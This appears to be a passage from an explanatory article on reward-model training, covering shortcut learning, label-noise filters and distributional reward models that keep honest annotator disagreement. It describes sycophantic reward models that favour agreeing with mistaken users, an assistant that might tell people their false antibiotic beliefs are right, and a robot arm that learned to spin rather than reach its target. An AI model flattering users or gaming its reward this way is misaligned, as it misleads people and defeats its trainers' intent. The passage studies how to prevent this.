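When the labels are correct and the reward model has learned a shortcut, developers need pairs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If only 200 of 10,000 pairs involve a mistaken user, a reward model that always favors agreement can get 98% of them right. If developers add 1,000 pairs with mistaken users, that model gets only 89% right, so relying on the shortcut raises the training loss much more. The two responses in each new pair should otherwise match in length and tone, or the reward model may learn a different shortcut.

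Movva and colleagues recommend collecting responses that protect against misleading associations, such as the one between sustainability and rejected responses in Community Alignment. For example, developers could add questions about sustainable travel so that the reward model also learns from cases where sustainability belongs in the answer.

A few pairs about mistaken users might not offset a difference found in much of the data. In OLMo 3's case, for example, a more sycophantic model wrote many of the preferred responses. Taking both responses from about equally sycophantic models would address the cause more directly.

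New pairs can also come from the trained model. For the robot arm that learned to spin, comparisons between spinning and touching the target would have exposed the problem, while more comparisons between ordinary attempts wouldn't have.

This repair depends on annotators labeling the new pairs correctly. If 60% of them wrongly favor antibiotics, a thousand more pairs about antibiotics will reinforce that mistake in the reward model.

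Outlier filters are especially risky when the cause is a learning error. Once a reward model favors agreement, its scores conflict with the few correct labels that favor contradicting a mistaken user. R3M would treat those labels as suspect and give them less weight, although they are the only evidence in the data against the shortcut of agreeing.

### Keeping honest disagreement

In Community Alignment, an estimated 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs to bullet points. Suppose each of them always chooses paragraphs and everyone else always chooses bullets. If developers take the majority vote of five randomly chosen annotators on each pair, paragraphs win only 4% of the time. If they use the robust penalty with e set to 18%, it counts every vote for paragraphs as an accident and fits a 100% preference for bullets.

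Pan and colleagues developed a filter that ignores a fixed share of labels, choosing those that conflict most with the labels on similar responses. It improved reward models' accuracy when the researchers had deliberately flipped some labels, and it worked best when the share it ignored roughly matched the share they had flipped. Matching that share to Cleanlab's estimate for HH-RLHF would mean ignoring 39% of the labels. Many of these could be sincere minority views, which conflict with the labels on similar responses just as mistakes do. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may fail when errors follow a systematic pattern, so it could also keep a mistake that most annotators share.

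Zhang and colleagues keep every annotator's label and train a distributional reward model, which predicts an average and a spread for each response's score. The difference between two responses' scores determines how likely each possible label is. A difference of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one.

Suppose the average difference between a blunt correction and a gentle one is zero. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of annotators will call the pair a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 23% will significantly prefer the blunt correction, 23% will significantly prefer the gentle one, and only 20% will call it a tie. An ordinary reward model would score the two corrections equally in both cases.

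Zhang and colleagues tested how well the method distinguished pairs that strongly divided annotators from pairs on which they agreed. They used AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, an ordinary reward model trained on majority votes scored 0.458 and the distributional model scored 0.615. Both were about 66% accurate at predicting individual annotators' preferences, so modeling the distribution did not reduce accuracy. But the distributional model is still a weak detector, and a developer who relied on it would misclassify many pairs.

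Once developers have found the response pairs that divide annotators, they can leave those pairs out of training, set a consistent policy for them, or adapt the assistant to each user. Movva and colleagues tried adapting to each annotator's preferences for paragraphs and bullet points. With up to 16 conversations from each annotator, they slightly improved predictions of that person's other choices. They limited the adjustment to formatting because adapting to people's political views could trap them in echo chambers.

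Evaluations need the same care. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge picked a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs that divided people, about as often as on pairs where people agreed. They also examined the 50 most divisive prompts that their model found in WildBench, a test that uses an AI judge. On 21 of them, the disagreement was about whether to comply or refuse, and the judge favored compliance every time. A developer who deliberately chose to refuse such requests would get a lower score for doing so.

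Treating a mistake as honest disagreement can also lead to the wrong fix. Suppose 60% of annotators choose the answer that agrees with a user's mistaken belief about antibiotics, and 40% choose the correction. A distributional model may mark the pair as divided. The developer might then leave the pair out of training and lose a chance to teach the correction, or adapt the assistant to each user, so that it tells people who hold the mistaken belief that they are right.
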